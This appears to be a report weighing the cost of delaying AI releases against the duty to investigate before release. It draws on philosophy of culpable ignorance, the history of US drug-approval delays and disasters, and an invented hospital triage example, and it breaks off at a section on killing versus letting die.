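# Opportunity costs of delayed AI deployment and the duty to investigate before release

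## What a duty of inquiry is and how delay can limit it

Developers usually test an AI system before they release it. If the system works, the people it would have helped go without it during the tests, and in medicine some of them may die. The opportunity cost of delay is the good the system would have done in the meantime. This worry is older than AI. Critics of slow drug approval speak of an "invisible graveyard", meaning the people who die because a useful treatment came late, though nobody can name them. Columnists now make the same complaint about software. Stinson (2026), for example, argued in *If Whoever Wins AI Wins* that slowing AI in health care puts patients at risk of harm.

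A duty of inquiry, as this report uses the term, is the moral duty to find out what an action may do to others before taking it. Most people accept this duty without having a name for it. *Information, Ignorance, and Obligations to Know* (Pongiglione, 2021) gives the example of a driver, who should check that nobody is standing behind the car before backing into a parking space. The duty also applies to releasing an AI system. How much a developer must find out first, when other people lose out from the delay, is much harder to settle than whether the duty exists.

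### When ignorance is no excuse

Ignorance often excuses people from blame. In *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, Alvarez and Littlejohn start with someone who spoons sugar into a cup of tea without knowing that it contains arsenic. The result is terrible, but the person is not to blame.

A doctor who prescribes without asking about allergies is in a worse position. New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner investigated a case from August 2012, in which a 60-year-old man went to a clinic with an infected leg. The clinic had had his penicillin allergy on file since 2010. At the end of a busy shift, a doctor decided to add a second antibiotic. The nurses were occupied, so to save time she fetched it herself and gave him flucloxacillin, which is a penicillin. She had not asked him about allergies or read his notes, and she had bypassed the prescribing software, which would have shown her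 an alert. He woke that night with a rash and severe itching and spent the next night in hospital. The Commissioner accepted that nobody could expect the doctor to remember the allergy from the previous day, but she was at fault for not asking.

Philosophers call her condition culpable ignorance, which means not knowing something because one failed to investigate as one should have. Guerrero (2007), in *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, gives a template for it. The person does not know some fact. She has either put an obstacle in her own way or skipped a step, such as looking something up or drawing an obvious inference. She ought to have acted differently, and her failure to do so produced the ignorance. Someone can be careless without meeting this last condition. If the man had never reacted to penicillin and his file had been blank, the doctor would still have been careless not to ask, but she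 would have learned nothing by asking, so her carelessness would not explain her ignorance.

In *Culpable Ignorance*, Holly Smith (1983) distinguished three views of whether people who are to blame for their ignorance are also to blame for the harm that follows. Their ignorance may be no excuse for the harm, a partial excuse, or a full excuse that leaves them to blame only for the earlier failure. She concluded that the first two views need moral luck, the idea that a person's blame can depend on how things happen to turn out, and she has since come to think that no argument for those views is available. Outcomes certainly depend on luck. Teresa Innes, a patient from Bradford in England, died after a similar failure to check. She was given a penicillin-based drug on a recommendation made without looking at her notes, according to the University of Leeds' *Antimicrobials*. On all three of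 Smith's views, the failure to check is itself blameworthy, so it makes sense to judge a release by the inquiry that came before it, and only then to ask about the harm.

Philosophers also disagree about whether people can be culpable for ignorance they were unaware of. Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, describes two camps. Volitionists hold that we are to blame only if we knew we should have informed ourselves better, while attributionists hold that it is enough if our ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains how volitionism leads to a regress that threatens to excuse nearly everybody. On the volitionist view, blame for an unwitting harm has to rest on an earlier failure to inquire, and if the person did not realise that this failure was wrong either, blame has to rest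 on something earlier still.

The dispute matters less for AI releases than one might expect, because a developer deciding whether to run one more safety test already knows that there is something it doesn't know, and both sides can blame it for not investigating. They disagree about what Pongiglione calls deep ignorance, where a person has no idea that there is anything to find out. Developers will be ignorant of some faults in AI systems in this way and may be blameless for missing them, although ignorance is a weaker excuse for a company whose job includes anticipating such faults.

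*Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025) sorts corporate failures by how much the company knew. Wilful blindness is deliberately avoiding the check that would reveal the truth, recklessness is consciously disregarding a known risk, and negligence is never investing in adequate checks. The paper's example of recklessness is a self-driving car company that validates its vision system on sunny-weather data, sees high error rates in simulated winter conditions, and sends the cars out in snow anyway. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) argues from the same ideas that developers must test partly autonomous systems extensively before deployment to avoid negligence, because these systems are less predictable than other technology.

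### How much inquiry is enough

A duty to inquire "extensively" cannot require endless inquiry. Wieland points out that a duty to question all one's beliefs would be poor advice, and that a duty to reflect "to some reasonable degree" is too vague to be useful. Guerrero does better by tying the required effort to the stakes. Suppose Jack and Jill each want to know whether an abandoned house is empty, Jack because he is counting the town's residents and Jill because she is about to demolish the house. Jack need only knock, look inside and shout, but Jill should check every room, perhaps twice. Even if they have the same evidence, Jill has to investigate more because of what she is about to do.

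Philosophers disagree about how far the effort of finding something out can excuse ignorance. Pongiglione reports Gwen Bradford's view that when ignorance would cause very serious harm, it is blameworthy almost regardless of how much effort it would have taken to find out. Pongiglione is more lenient toward ordinary people. She holds that when good information is hard to get, a person who has tried as hard as she can, given her time and expertise, is not to blame. She also reports Steve Vanderheiden's proposal that states and firms should have the most demanding duties to know, because they have greater capacity to find things out. For an AI company, the stakes are high and the capacity to investigate is large, so I see no reading of this literature that would make its duty light.

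On Pongiglione's account, the duty of inquiry derives from other moral duties, such as not harming people or promoting their welfare. Holly Smith's later work, discussed in Swenson's *Subjective Deontology and the Duty to Gather Information* (2016), likewise ties it to the duties that the information would help a person carry out. This means delay can limit the duty. If we must investigate for the sake of the people our action will affect, an investigation that leaves them worse off overall by delaying the action no longer serves its purpose.

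Emergency medicine shows how the danger of delay can limit a duty of inquiry. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, needs antibiotics fast. Under *The 2021 Dutch Working Party on Antibiotic Policy (SWAB) guidelines*, a doctor treating a sepsis patient with a penicillin allergy on file should find out about the allergy if possible. If no information is available, the doctor generally avoids penicillin and gives an antibiotic of a related class. This accounts for the possible allergy without delaying treatment, and it is much easier to do because a tolerable substitute exists. Caution still has drawbacks. According to the same guidelines, true allergy is relatively rare among patients who report one, and *Improving antimicrobial stewardship with penicillin allergy testing* cites a retrospective study in which sepsis patients with an allergy label were less likely to get their first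 intravenous dose within an hour of diagnosis. A retrospective study cannot prove that the label caused the delay, but that explanation is plausible.

Such decisions have to be judged without hindsight. Australian Emergency Law's *emergency decision making harm and negligence* (2020) considers a patient who goes blind from an allergy to an emergency drug and then sues. Whether the doctor was negligent depends on what was reasonable for someone in the doctor's position at the time, given how likely the allergy was, and not on the outcome. Likewise, a developer who tests for months and finds nothing wrong was not necessarily mistaken to test.

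### Who pays for the wait

A lawsuit by an English fireman led to a clear statement of when haste is justified. In July 1951 a woman was trapped under a heavy vehicle 200 or 300 yards from the fire station at Watford. The one vehicle fitted to carry the station's heavy jack was out on other work, so the officer in charge had the jack loaded onto an ordinary lorry, where it couldn't be tied down. The driver braked suddenly, and the jack slid and badly injured the fireman's leg. His lawyer argued that the officer should have called the station at St Albans, seven miles away, which would have taken about ten minutes longer.

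The fireman lost his case, *Watt v Hertfordshire County Council* (1954), in the England and Wales Court of Appeal. Lord Justice Denning said that the fireman would certainly have won if the accident had happened in a commercial enterprise with no emergency. He distinguished making a profit from "the human end to save life or limb", and said that only the latter justified taking considerable risk. Even in an emergency, he thought, ambulances should not shoot past red lights. Benefits short of rescue also count for something. Lord Justice Singleton quoted an earlier judge's remark that trains held to five miles an hour would have fewer accidents but would slow national life intolerably.

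I would be careful about applying the case to AI, because the firemen knew about the loose jack and were prepared to take the risk, whereas patients whose hospital installs a new system usually haven't agreed to such a risk. Denning's distinction between ends does apply, because the burdens of testing an AI system also fall on different people.

Some of the losses from delay and inquiry fall on the investigator. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the downside of safety testing in ordinary research and development as a delay in deployment or, at worst, lost investment and perhaps some damage to reputation. These losses are real and affect what we can reasonably ask of a small company, much as the effort required affects what we can ask of a private person. They do not entitle a company to risk other people's safety.

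Other losses fall on third parties. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a year-long pause in AI development for safety work, acknowledges that the pause "is not free", since customers would wait a year longer for each improvement in service. How serious this is depends on the service. A delay to a better writing assistant is an inconvenience, but a delay to a tool that catches heart attacks could be fatal. Only losses like these, to the people who wait, make the opportunity-cost argument a moral one. The same delay can lose the company a sale and leave a patient untreated, so the appeal to patients may be both sincere and convenient. A rough check is to suppose that the developer would lose nothing by waiting, and see how much of the case for release is left.

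### The argument and what it leaves open

With the company's own losses set aside, the argument runs as follows.

1. Testing an AI system before release takes time.
2. If people had the system during that time, it would do good.
3. Good forgone counts morally, and so do the people who go without it.
4. So, beyond some point, more testing is wrong.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second assumes part of what the tests are meant to establish, because until they are finished the developer can say at most that the system would probably do more good than harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), in a discussion of developers' negligence, warns against letting them predict benefits with confidence while their lawyers maintain that the harms were impossible to predict. The warning is fair, but a critic who treats every feared harm as established and every expected benefit as marketing makes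 the same mistake in reverse.

Few people would reject the third premise outright. The main disagreement is about whether a death caused by a release counts for more than a death the release would have prevented.

Even if all three premises are granted, the conclusion follows only with another premise, that at some point the next test is likely to reveal too little to be worth the wait. This is plausible for most testing, since a sensible tester looks first for the most likely and most serious faults. But even then, the argument establishes only that a stopping point exists, which could be three days or three years away.

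People also draw different practical conclusions from it, often without noticing that they have switched between them:

- Test less. The developer accepts that it will know less at release, in return for releasing sooner.
- Test faster. The developer hires more testers or runs trials side by side. It need not give up any knowledge, and the extra cost falls mainly on the developer.
- Test after release. The developer keeps investigating, but the first users carry the risk in the meantime.

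Proof that waiting causes deaths is a reason for any of these, but it does not show which is best. If anything, it supports testing faster where possible. A company that says patients are dying while it tests has a strong reason to spend more on finishing sooner, and it should explain why it has not done so before it asks to skip the test.

Two different mistakes are possible, and the rest of the subject turns on how to trade one against the other.

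| | The system does more good than harm | The system does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases it | Correct release | Mistaken release (a Type I error in drug approval) |
| The developer holds it back | Mistaken delay (a Type II error in drug approval) | Correct delay |

The labels describe how the decision fits the facts about the system, not whether anyone is to blame. A developer can make a mistaken release after an excellent investigation, like the person with the arsenic in the sugar. It can also release a good system by luck, without investigating at all.

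### A triage tool

An example will make the trade concrete, and later sections return to it. All the numbers in it are invented.

A company has built an AI tool for hospital triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how urgently they need care. If the tool is sound, it would save 10 lives a week at full use. There is a 10% chance that it has a hidden fault, which would cause 2,000 deaths before anyone noticed. The company's safety team proposes holding the tool back for eight weeks to test it.

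The company cannot claim deep ignorance, because it knows about the 10%. It does not yet know how likely the test is to detect the fault if it exists, or how soon hospitals would be making full use of the tool if the company released it today.

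## What drug approval shows about waiting and about haste

The case against long testing developed in a dispute, now more than sixty years old, over how the United States approves medicines. Both critics and defenders of the regulator cite death counts. Some of these counts are much better supported than others, and the most famous, about heart drugs called beta-blockers, is among the weaker.

### Thalidomide and the law of 1962

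Thalidomide went on sale in Germany in 1957, marketed as an unusually safe sedative. Companies eventually sold it in more than 40 countries, and many pregnant women took it for morning sickness. In 1960 an American firm applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval to sell it. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, held up the application while she looked into reports of nerve damage. In 1961 news came from Europe that the drug caused severe deformities in babies. It harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimated that American approval might have caused 10,000 to 19,000 more cases.

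Kelsey's caution about thalidomide spared thousands of children, but more testing might not have. She was looking for a different harm, and when scientists later gave the drug to animals, 13 of 22 experiments failed to show the birth defects. The delay protected children because other countries were already using the drug, and the damage there came to light in time. If every country had held the drug back for the same laboratory tests, they might all have approved it.

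Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. The previous law, from 1938, required companies to show that a drug was safe and gave the FDA up to 180 days to object. The new law also required proof that the drug worked, removed the time limit, and gave the FDA control over human trials. This was an odd response to thalidomide, because the drug's problem was safety and the old law had already kept it off the American market. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959 on a different complaint, that companies charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value, and the thalidomide scandal helped his bill pass.

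Approvals then slowed. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the FDA from a free-market lobby, collects the figures. The average review took seven months in 1962 and thirty in 1967. Among drugs introduced in both the United States and Britain, those from 1962 to 1965 reached the American market an average of six months earlier, while those from 1966 to 1971 reached it fifteen months later. Critics called this gap the "drug lag", and it lasted. Of the 204 new drugs introduced in the United States between 1977 and 1987, 114 were already available in Britain, and had been for an average of more than five years.

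A lag harms patients only if the late drugs are better than the ones they already have, and it might be justified if it kept out dangerous ones. Critics have some evidence that the longer American wait did little to improve safety. The study behind the 1977–87 figures found only a small difference between the two countries in how many drugs they later withdrew on safety grounds.

The economist Alex Tabarrok is among the critics who write of an "invisible graveyard". In the Foundation for Economic Education's *A Deadly Caution* (2015), he argues that the FDA leans towards caution because newspapers report on the victims of a bad drug it approved, but not on people who suffer because it held back a good one. He adds that mistaken approvals tend to get corrected, because doctors and researchers keep learning about a drug once it is on sale, while a drug the agency rejects is rarely reconsidered.

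### What Peltzman measured

The drug-lag studies measured delay in months. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, tried to find out whether drug buyers had gained or lost from the 1962 law.

Peltzman first estimated how many new drugs there would have been without the law. He fitted a simple model to the years 1948 to 1962, in which the yearly number of new drugs depended on how many prescriptions pharmacies sold, how much people spent on doctors, and the number of drugs that companies had already developed. For the years after 1962, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but the actual number was about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap of 25 to the law.

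The law was meant to keep useless drugs off the market, so losing 25 drugs a year would do no harm if those drugs were useless. Peltzman used sales data to test whether useless drugs had been common before 1962. If advertising persuades doctors to prescribe a useless drug, they should stop after a few years' experience with it. So if many new drugs from that period were useless, new drugs should have lost market share as doctors got to know them, and he allowed four years for this. Drugs introduced between 1960 and 1962 held 8.3% of their markets after one year and still held 8.3% after four, although their prices had fallen slightly relative to those of older drugs.

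From these figures he calculated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid. One year's new drugs before the law yielded a surplus of about $43 million in their first year on the market, while buyers wasted only $0.4 million on drugs that disappointed. He estimated that the law was depriving buyers of $330 million to $400 million over the whole lives of each year's missing drugs, much like a 5 to 10% tax on all prescriptions. He warned readers not to take these numbers too literally.

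The law may not account for all 25 missing drugs, because the yearly count had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before it passed. Peltzman's model attributes that earlier fall to market conditions, but it rests on only fifteen years of data. Gieringer, who wanted to take away the FDA's power to ban drugs and so had no motive to defend it, pointed out that other countries saw a similar decline and that companies may have voluntarily become more careful after thalidomide. But the United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61 and only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. Something particular to the United States must have made a large difference, and the law is the obvious candidate, even if it does not explain the whole gap.

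The objection to using sales is more serious. If doctors can't tell whether a drug works, steady sales don't show that it does. Doctors probably can tell with a painkiller, but no doctor sees enough patients to notice whether a drug lowers their risk of dying from 10% to 8%. Peltzman checked his result against hospital sales, assuming that hospital buyers were better informed. In their first year, the pre-1962 drugs took 5.6% of hospital sales in their categories and 14.0% of sales elsewhere, which looks like scepticism among hospital buyers. But after four years the hospital share had risen to 11.8%, close to the 13.6% elsewhere. This is good evidence that advertising was not simply fooling ordinary doctors, but it doesn't rule out an error that hospital doctors shared.

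The article also doesn't cover safety, which Peltzman addressed in a longer study. According to Gieringer, Peltzman estimated there that the benefit from fewer drug injuries was under $50 million and the cost of delaying especially effective drugs was $200 million.

Nearly fifty years later, Mulligan (2021), in *Peltzman Revisited*, looked for cases where a drug's quality is already known, such as generics. Doctors have prescribed the original for years by the time a competitor applies to copy it, so slow approval doesn't protect patients from a useless drug and mainly keeps prices up. The FDA approved 1,286 generic applications in the two years to April 2017 and 1,754 in the next two, after it made competition a priority. Relative to other prices, drug prices rose 3.7% in the first period and fell 1.5% in the second. Mulligan's evidence makes a good case for approving copies quickly, but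 it has little bearing on how long to test something new.

### The beta-blocker deaths

Most popular versions of the argument use the same example, beta-blockers, which slow the heart and help prevent a second heart attack in people who have survived a first. Williams (2018), in *The Food and Drug Administration’s Invisible Victims*, writes that when the FDA approved one for this use in 1981, it boasted that the drug might save up to 17,000 lives a year. He concludes that as many as 100,000 people had died waiting for it. (He also calls mistaken delay the Type I error, reversing the usual labels.) His wording follows the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* almost exactly, and the endnotes to that article list no FDA document.

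The figures from the time are lower. The FDA estimated that the newly approved drug, timolol, could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, according to the *Wall Street Journal* of 27 November 1981, which Gieringer cites. The National Heart, Lung and Blood Institute, a government research body, expected another beta-blocker, propranolol, to save at least 6,500 lives a year, according to Time's *Hope after heart attacks*.

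Time's report also gives figures for checking the 17,000. About 350,000 Americans a year survived a heart attack, and about 10% of them, or 35,000, died within the following year. Saving 6,500 lives would mean preventing just under a fifth of those deaths, while saving 17,000 would mean preventing nearly half. The higher figure is possible, since a beta-blocker can also prevent deaths in later years, but neither Williams nor the institute explains how it was calculated.

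The total of 100,000 deaths may predate the FDA's estimate of 17,000 a year. The *Wall Street Journal* ran an editorial called "100,000 Killed" on 2 November 1981, more than three weeks before it printed that estimate. Six years at 17,000 deaths a year gives 102,000, but ten years at 10,000 a year also gives 100,000. William Wardell, a leading scholar of drug regulation, had already claimed 10,000 deaths a year for a third beta-blocker, practolol.

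The different totals come from different choices of yearly rate and starting date.

| When the delay is taken to begin | Lives a year | Length of delay | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication of the timolol trial in 1981 | 6,500–10,000 | 7 months | 4,000–5,800 |
| First clinical evidence in 1974 | 6,500–10,000 | 7 years | 45,000–70,000 |
| Mid-1970s, using the higher rate | up to 17,000 | about 6 years | up to 100,000 |

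The first two rows are Gieringer's, and their totals differ only because they start counting from different dates. Trials had pointed towards a benefit by 1974, and European regulators had approved several beta-blockers for this use. Stronger evidence came in 1981, when the government institute stopped its large propranolol trial early because the drug was working so well. The two sides disagree about whether the FDA should have acted on the earlier trials, so counting from 1974 assumes the critics are right.

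The FDA had a reason to hesitate. Its commissioner, Donald Kennedy, said the agency suspected some beta-blockers of causing tumours and had asked for long animal studies. Wardell replied, in a passage quoted in *Deadly Overcaution*, that practolol's side effects were trivial next to 10,000 lives a year. Practolol is also on Gieringer's list of drug disasters, with about 1,000 injury claims in Britain, 100 of them severe. Even if all those claims were valid, the lives saved would outnumber the injuries, provided the 10,000 figure is right.

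All three rows assume that every suitable patient would have taken the drug, which rarely happens. A national survey in 1960–62 found that treatment was controlling high blood pressure in only 11.9% of people who had it, although good drugs had been available for years. A public campaign in the early 1970s raised this to 45% or more. In 1999, eighteen years after the FDA approved the beta-blocker timolol, the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Policy and Health Issues in the News* reported that too few eligible heart attack patients were getting beta-blockers.

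*Deadly Overcaution* answers part of this well, though for a different drug. Doctors take up a new drug gradually, but if approval comes seven years late, every later stage of uptake does too. The slow start therefore does not reduce the long-run loss, which is the length of the delay multiplied by the yearly benefit at the drug's final level of use. But the critics still have to use that final level, which may be well below 100%. If 45% of suitable patients had ended up taking beta-blockers, Gieringer's seven-year total would fall to between 20,000 and 32,000.

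The estimates also assume that the drug works as well in ordinary practice as it did in trials, and that patients had no other way to get such a drug. But propranolol had been on sale in the United States since 1968 for other conditions, and doctors could legally prescribe it to heart attack survivors, though Gieringer says they were usually reluctant to. Any doctors who did prescribe it were already saving some of the lives that the estimates count as lost.

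The delay probably caused thousands of deaths, and perhaps tens of thousands if the FDA could reasonably have approved a beta-blocker in the mid-1970s. That loss is heavy enough to support the argument without the 100,000 figure.

Other totals have grown as writers repeated them. Misoprostol prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers can cause. *Deadly Overcaution* estimated that it could have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives during the FDA's nine-and-a-half-month review. Econlib (2017) gives the same range as a yearly figure, counts from when other countries first allowed the drug, and arrives at more than 20,000 and as many as 50,000 deaths. Gieringer put the loss from delay in general at "tens of thousands of lives per decade". *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) changes this to "hundreds of thousands", a total that requires adding several decades together.

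Streptokinase is a stronger example that has had less attention. The drug dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks, and trials had shown that it cut deaths in hospital by 18%. American hospitals treated about 700,000 heart attack patients a year, of whom 9% died there, so the drug could have saved about 11,000 people a year. The FDA took two years to approve its use by injection into a vein, which implies about 22,000 deaths from the delay. This calculation, also from *Deadly Overcaution*, still assumes that every patient would have received the drug, but it uses a measured effect on deaths and counts the delay from the day the company applied.

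### The Covid vaccines

The 25 drugs a year that Peltzman estimated were missing never existed, so nobody can say which diseases they would have treated. Mulligan points out that a pandemic vaccine is different because everyone knew which disease it was for, official statistics tracked the deaths, and people could see what else they were giving up while they waited.

Moderna finished designing its vaccine on 13 January 2020. It had made a first batch for trials by 7 February and gave the first dose to a volunteer on 16 March. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. For about nine of those eleven months, only trial volunteers could get Moderna's vaccine.

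Mulligan estimates what a further six months would have cost the United States, and does it in two ways. The simpler way counts deaths. At 500,000 Covid deaths a year, half a year brings 250,000, and a vaccine that is 90% effective would prevent 225,000 of them. He values each at $2.1 million, which makes $0.47 trillion. (The usual American figure is nearer $10 million. Mulligan scales it down because the people who died of Covid would on average have had about 4 more years in good health, against 19 for the general population.)

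His second method adds the cost of avoiding the virus. While people wait for a vaccine, they close schools, stop travelling and put off seeing a doctor, as a fifth of American adults did even for serious health problems. By this method, a six-month delay costs between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, depending on how much a vaccine would have revived the economy and reduced deaths. Most of that comes from lost activity, which a count of deaths would miss.

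By the simpler method, each week of delay led to about 8,700 deaths. This estimate is too high, since many people refused the vaccine, but even half as many deaths would be terrible. We can't apply the figure to all eleven months and conclude that the trials themselves killed hundreds of thousands of people, because the 90% was known only from the trials. In March 2020 the vaccine might have done nothing, or might have harmed some of the many millions of healthy people who would take it. The expected loss from each week of waiting was then 8,700 lives multiplied by the chance that the vaccine worked, and this had to be weighed against the expected harm from not waiting. Mulligan's figures apply in full only to the period after the trial results were in, when only the review remained.

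The vaccines also arrived sooner than almost anyone had predicted. In March 2020 the director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases told the Senate that a vaccine would take at least a year to a year and a half. The federal programme Operation Warp Speed then spent $20 billion on research, advance orders and building up production while the trials were still running, and by the end of December companies had shipped at least 14 million doses. Much of the gain came from paying to do these steps at the same time rather than from testing less.

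### Drugs that came out too soon

Rare side effects often appear only after a drug goes on sale and many more people take it. GAO, the audit office of Congress, noted in 1990 that trials before approval test a drug under controlled conditions on a relatively small sample of the people who will use it, which limits what they can reveal about its risks. Wardell, although a critic of the FDA, pointed out that a drug tried by a few hundred or a few thousand patients under supervision may reach several million in its first year on sale.

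Gieringer lists the worst drug disasters between 1950 and 1980, and the three largest were all in the 1960s, in countries with looser rules than America's. Besides thalidomide, these involved clioquinol, a treatment for diarrhoea that killed about 500 people in Japan and disabled thousands more, and inhalers with a concentrated form of the asthma drug isoproterenol, which killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere. Gieringer accepts that avoiding such disasters is a fair measure of the American system's value. He also thinks luck played a large part, because clioquinol and isoproterenol were already on sale in the United States without similar harm, and testing before release would probably have missed the problem with the inhalers.

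When the FDA sped up its reviews, it approved some unsafe drugs. In 1982 it put Oraflex, a new arthritis drug, on a fast track and relied partly on foreign data. The drug killed 11 people in the United States and about 60 in Britain before it was withdrawn. A Los Angeles Times investigation (2000) examined seven later drugs that were also withdrawn, and found that doctors and others had reported them as suspected causes of 1,002 deaths. Patients needed none of the seven to stay alive, and one was a heartburn treatment.

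In some of these cases, the FDA's own staff had identified the danger before approval. The Pulitzer Prizes' account of the investigation describes Posicor, a blood pressure drug that the FDA approved in June 1997 although its specialists had found that it might fatally disrupt the heart's rhythm. It was off the market a year later, suspected in 100 deaths. In July 1997 the FDA approved the painkiller Duract, after its medical officers had warned repeatedly about liver damage. Senior officials approved both drugs despite dangers that testing had already found, so the failures were not due to too little time spent on testing.

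The count of 1,002 reported deaths should be treated as cautiously as the beta-blocker figures. A report that names a drug as a suspect does not prove that the drug caused the death, since the patient may have died of the original illness. But *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) cites an estimate that the FDA's voluntary reporting system receives fewer than 10% of all adverse reactions. Multiplying 1,002 by ten would be wrong, because doctors may be more likely to report a death than a rash, and some of the reported deaths had other causes. The true toll could be well above or below 1,002.

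People also disagree about whether deadlines make reviews careless. In 1992 Congress allowed the FDA to charge companies fees and in return required it to meet targets for how quickly it reviewed new drugs. Tomas Philipson and colleagues, whose work Mulligan summarises, found that the change brought patients large benefits with very little loss of safety. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. Both could be right, because faster reviews may be worth having on average even if decisions rushed at the last moment are worse. A developer with a fixed launch date should pay attention to the second finding.

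### Harm that looks like the disease

Thalidomide's victims were easy to recognise because the deformities were unusual. The children who died from isoproterenol inhalers were much harder to notice, because they had asthma and seemed to have died of it. Researchers had linked the inhalers to deaths by 1964, but the first public warning came three years later.

The clearest case involves drugs for irregular heartbeats. People who have had a heart attack often have extra, irregular beats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected them to prevent deaths and prescribed them widely in the 1980s. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this in heart attack survivors whose irregular beats the drugs suppressed, randomly giving them either the drug or a placebo. In 1989 it found that patients on two of the drugs, flecainide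 and encainide, were dying more than twice as often as patients on the placebo.

Both drugs were on the market by then, and no doctor could have seen this in the clinic, because a doctor whose patient dies suddenly after a heart attack blames the heart attack. Sales had peaked in 1987 and 1988, and sales of drugs of this type fell by 75% after the trial.

Some critics put the national toll at 6,000 to 25,000 extra deaths a year. *Impact of the Food and Drug Administration Approval of Flecainide* tested this against national statistics. Deaths from coronary disease fell steadily, from 126 per 100,000 people in 1985 to 103 in 1990, without rising while the drugs were popular or dropping suddenly when doctors stopped prescribing them. The study concluded that the statistics easily rule out even 6,000 extra deaths a year. Whoever produced the larger estimates probably multiplied an effect from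 a trial by too many patients, the same kind of mistake made by the people who counted 100,000 beta-blocker deaths.

A smaller toll could still have gone unseen. In a country of about 240 million people, 6,000 deaths is 2.5 per 100,000, and the death rate was already falling by between 4 and 5 per 100,000 every year. Anyone who was not looking for even that many deaths would have seen only a slower decline than usual. The victims of a mistaken release are therefore sometimes as hard to see as those of a mistaken delay. This weakens Tabarrok's claim that mistaken releases get corrected, since correction depends on the harm being strange enough to notice or on somebody running a controlled trial.

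The trade-off between waiting and haste also affects what a test should measure. In 1987 an FDA committee declined to recommend TPA, a drug that dissolves clots, because it wanted evidence that patients lived longer, not just that their clots dissolved. An editorial in *Science* objected that such a drug "should no longer have to answer whether such an action prolongs life." Two years later the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) showed that an equally sensible inference, that patients with steadier heartbeats would live longer, was wrong. The FDA still approves some drugs early based on such indirect measures, with further trials to follow, and some of those trials have shown no benefit.

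The triage tool from the previous section could fail the way flecainide did. If it ranks certain heart patients as less urgent than they are, some of them will die in the waiting room or soon after, and their records will give heart disease as the cause of death. Hospitals could use the tool for a long time before anyone suspected it, especially if it also made the queue move faster.

### Evidence that nobody would otherwise collect

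Approval rules delay drugs, but they also make companies test them. A firm that can sell a drug without proving that it works has little reason to pay for a large trial, which might show that the drug doesn't work and whose results competitors can read. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that getting companies to produce this evidence is the most useful thing about the American system. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski's view that nobody knew much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to study them.

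For decades, for example, companies had sold amphetamines for weight loss, in many combinations, while experts disagreed about whether they worked. According to the FDA, in the 1970s the agency reviewed 200 recent trials with 10,000 patients and decided that the drugs worked against obesity and that labels should recommend them only for short-term use. Doctors could then use the drugs more sensibly.

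Peltzman considered this kind of benefit. He reasoned that if buyers had distrusted all new drugs because so many were useless, a trustworthy certificate should have raised demand for the good ones and encouraged companies to develop more. The number of new drugs instead fell sharply, so any such effect was too weak to offset the burden of certification. This is a fair argument about the number of drugs, but it leaves out what doctors learned about which drugs to use and when, which would not necessarily show up in sales.

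Evidence can also come from outside the approval process. The propranolol trial that settled the question about beta-blockers came from a government institute, and CAST took place after the FDA had approved flecainide. But companies have the strongest reason to investigate a product before they are allowed to sell it. The AI Now Institute notes that the FDA has considerably less leverage once a product is in use.

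The best figures in this debate, such as those for streptokinase, come from trials that measured deaths. Anyone making the opportunity-cost argument for AI needs similar evidence, because the number of people who die while a system is held back can't be estimated without measuring how many lives it saves. The AI Now Institute complains that AI policy has concentrated on possible harms and that developers are seldom asked to show that their systems do any good.

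### How AI differs from drugs

A drug's molecule does not change, so what a trial found about timolol in 1981 is still true and benefits every later patient. AI developers often change the model inside a product several times a year, which makes each test less useful because its results may reveal little about the next version. But a developer that runs a system on its own servers can change or withdraw it much faster than a company can recall pills.

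Drugs also come with a dose and a list of approved uses, so a trial can test a specific claim. The triage tool is similar because it has one use and hospitals record who dies. A general-purpose model may write a letter for one person and advise another about chest pain, and no trial could cover everything people will do with it. The AI Now Institute therefore thinks drug-style review suits particular applications of AI much better than the underlying models, whose possible harms may be impossible to list in advance.

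For the opportunity-cost argument, the most important difference between drugs and AI is how long testing and review take. Companies spent between two and ten years testing a drug on people, and around 1990 the FDA's review took another 29 months on average. Tests of an AI system often last days or weeks, so the drug-lag figures, which describe years of waiting, do not apply to AI. Short delays can still do serious harm if the product is good enough. The FDA estimated that holding timolol back for eight weeks would have led to between 1,000 and 1,500 deaths. Short tests also miss harms that develop slowly. Pregnant women took the hormone DES, and years later it caused cancer in their daughters.

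## Whether harm from releasing counts for more than harm from waiting

The death counts in the dispute over drug approval give equal weight to a patient killed by a bad drug and a patient who dies for want of a good one. But many philosophers hold that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. If they are right, the 2,000 deaths that a faulty triage tool would cause count for more than 2,000 deaths that a sound tool would prevent. How much more depends partly on who is making patients wait, since regulators, developers and doctors hold back help in different ways.

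### Killing and letting die

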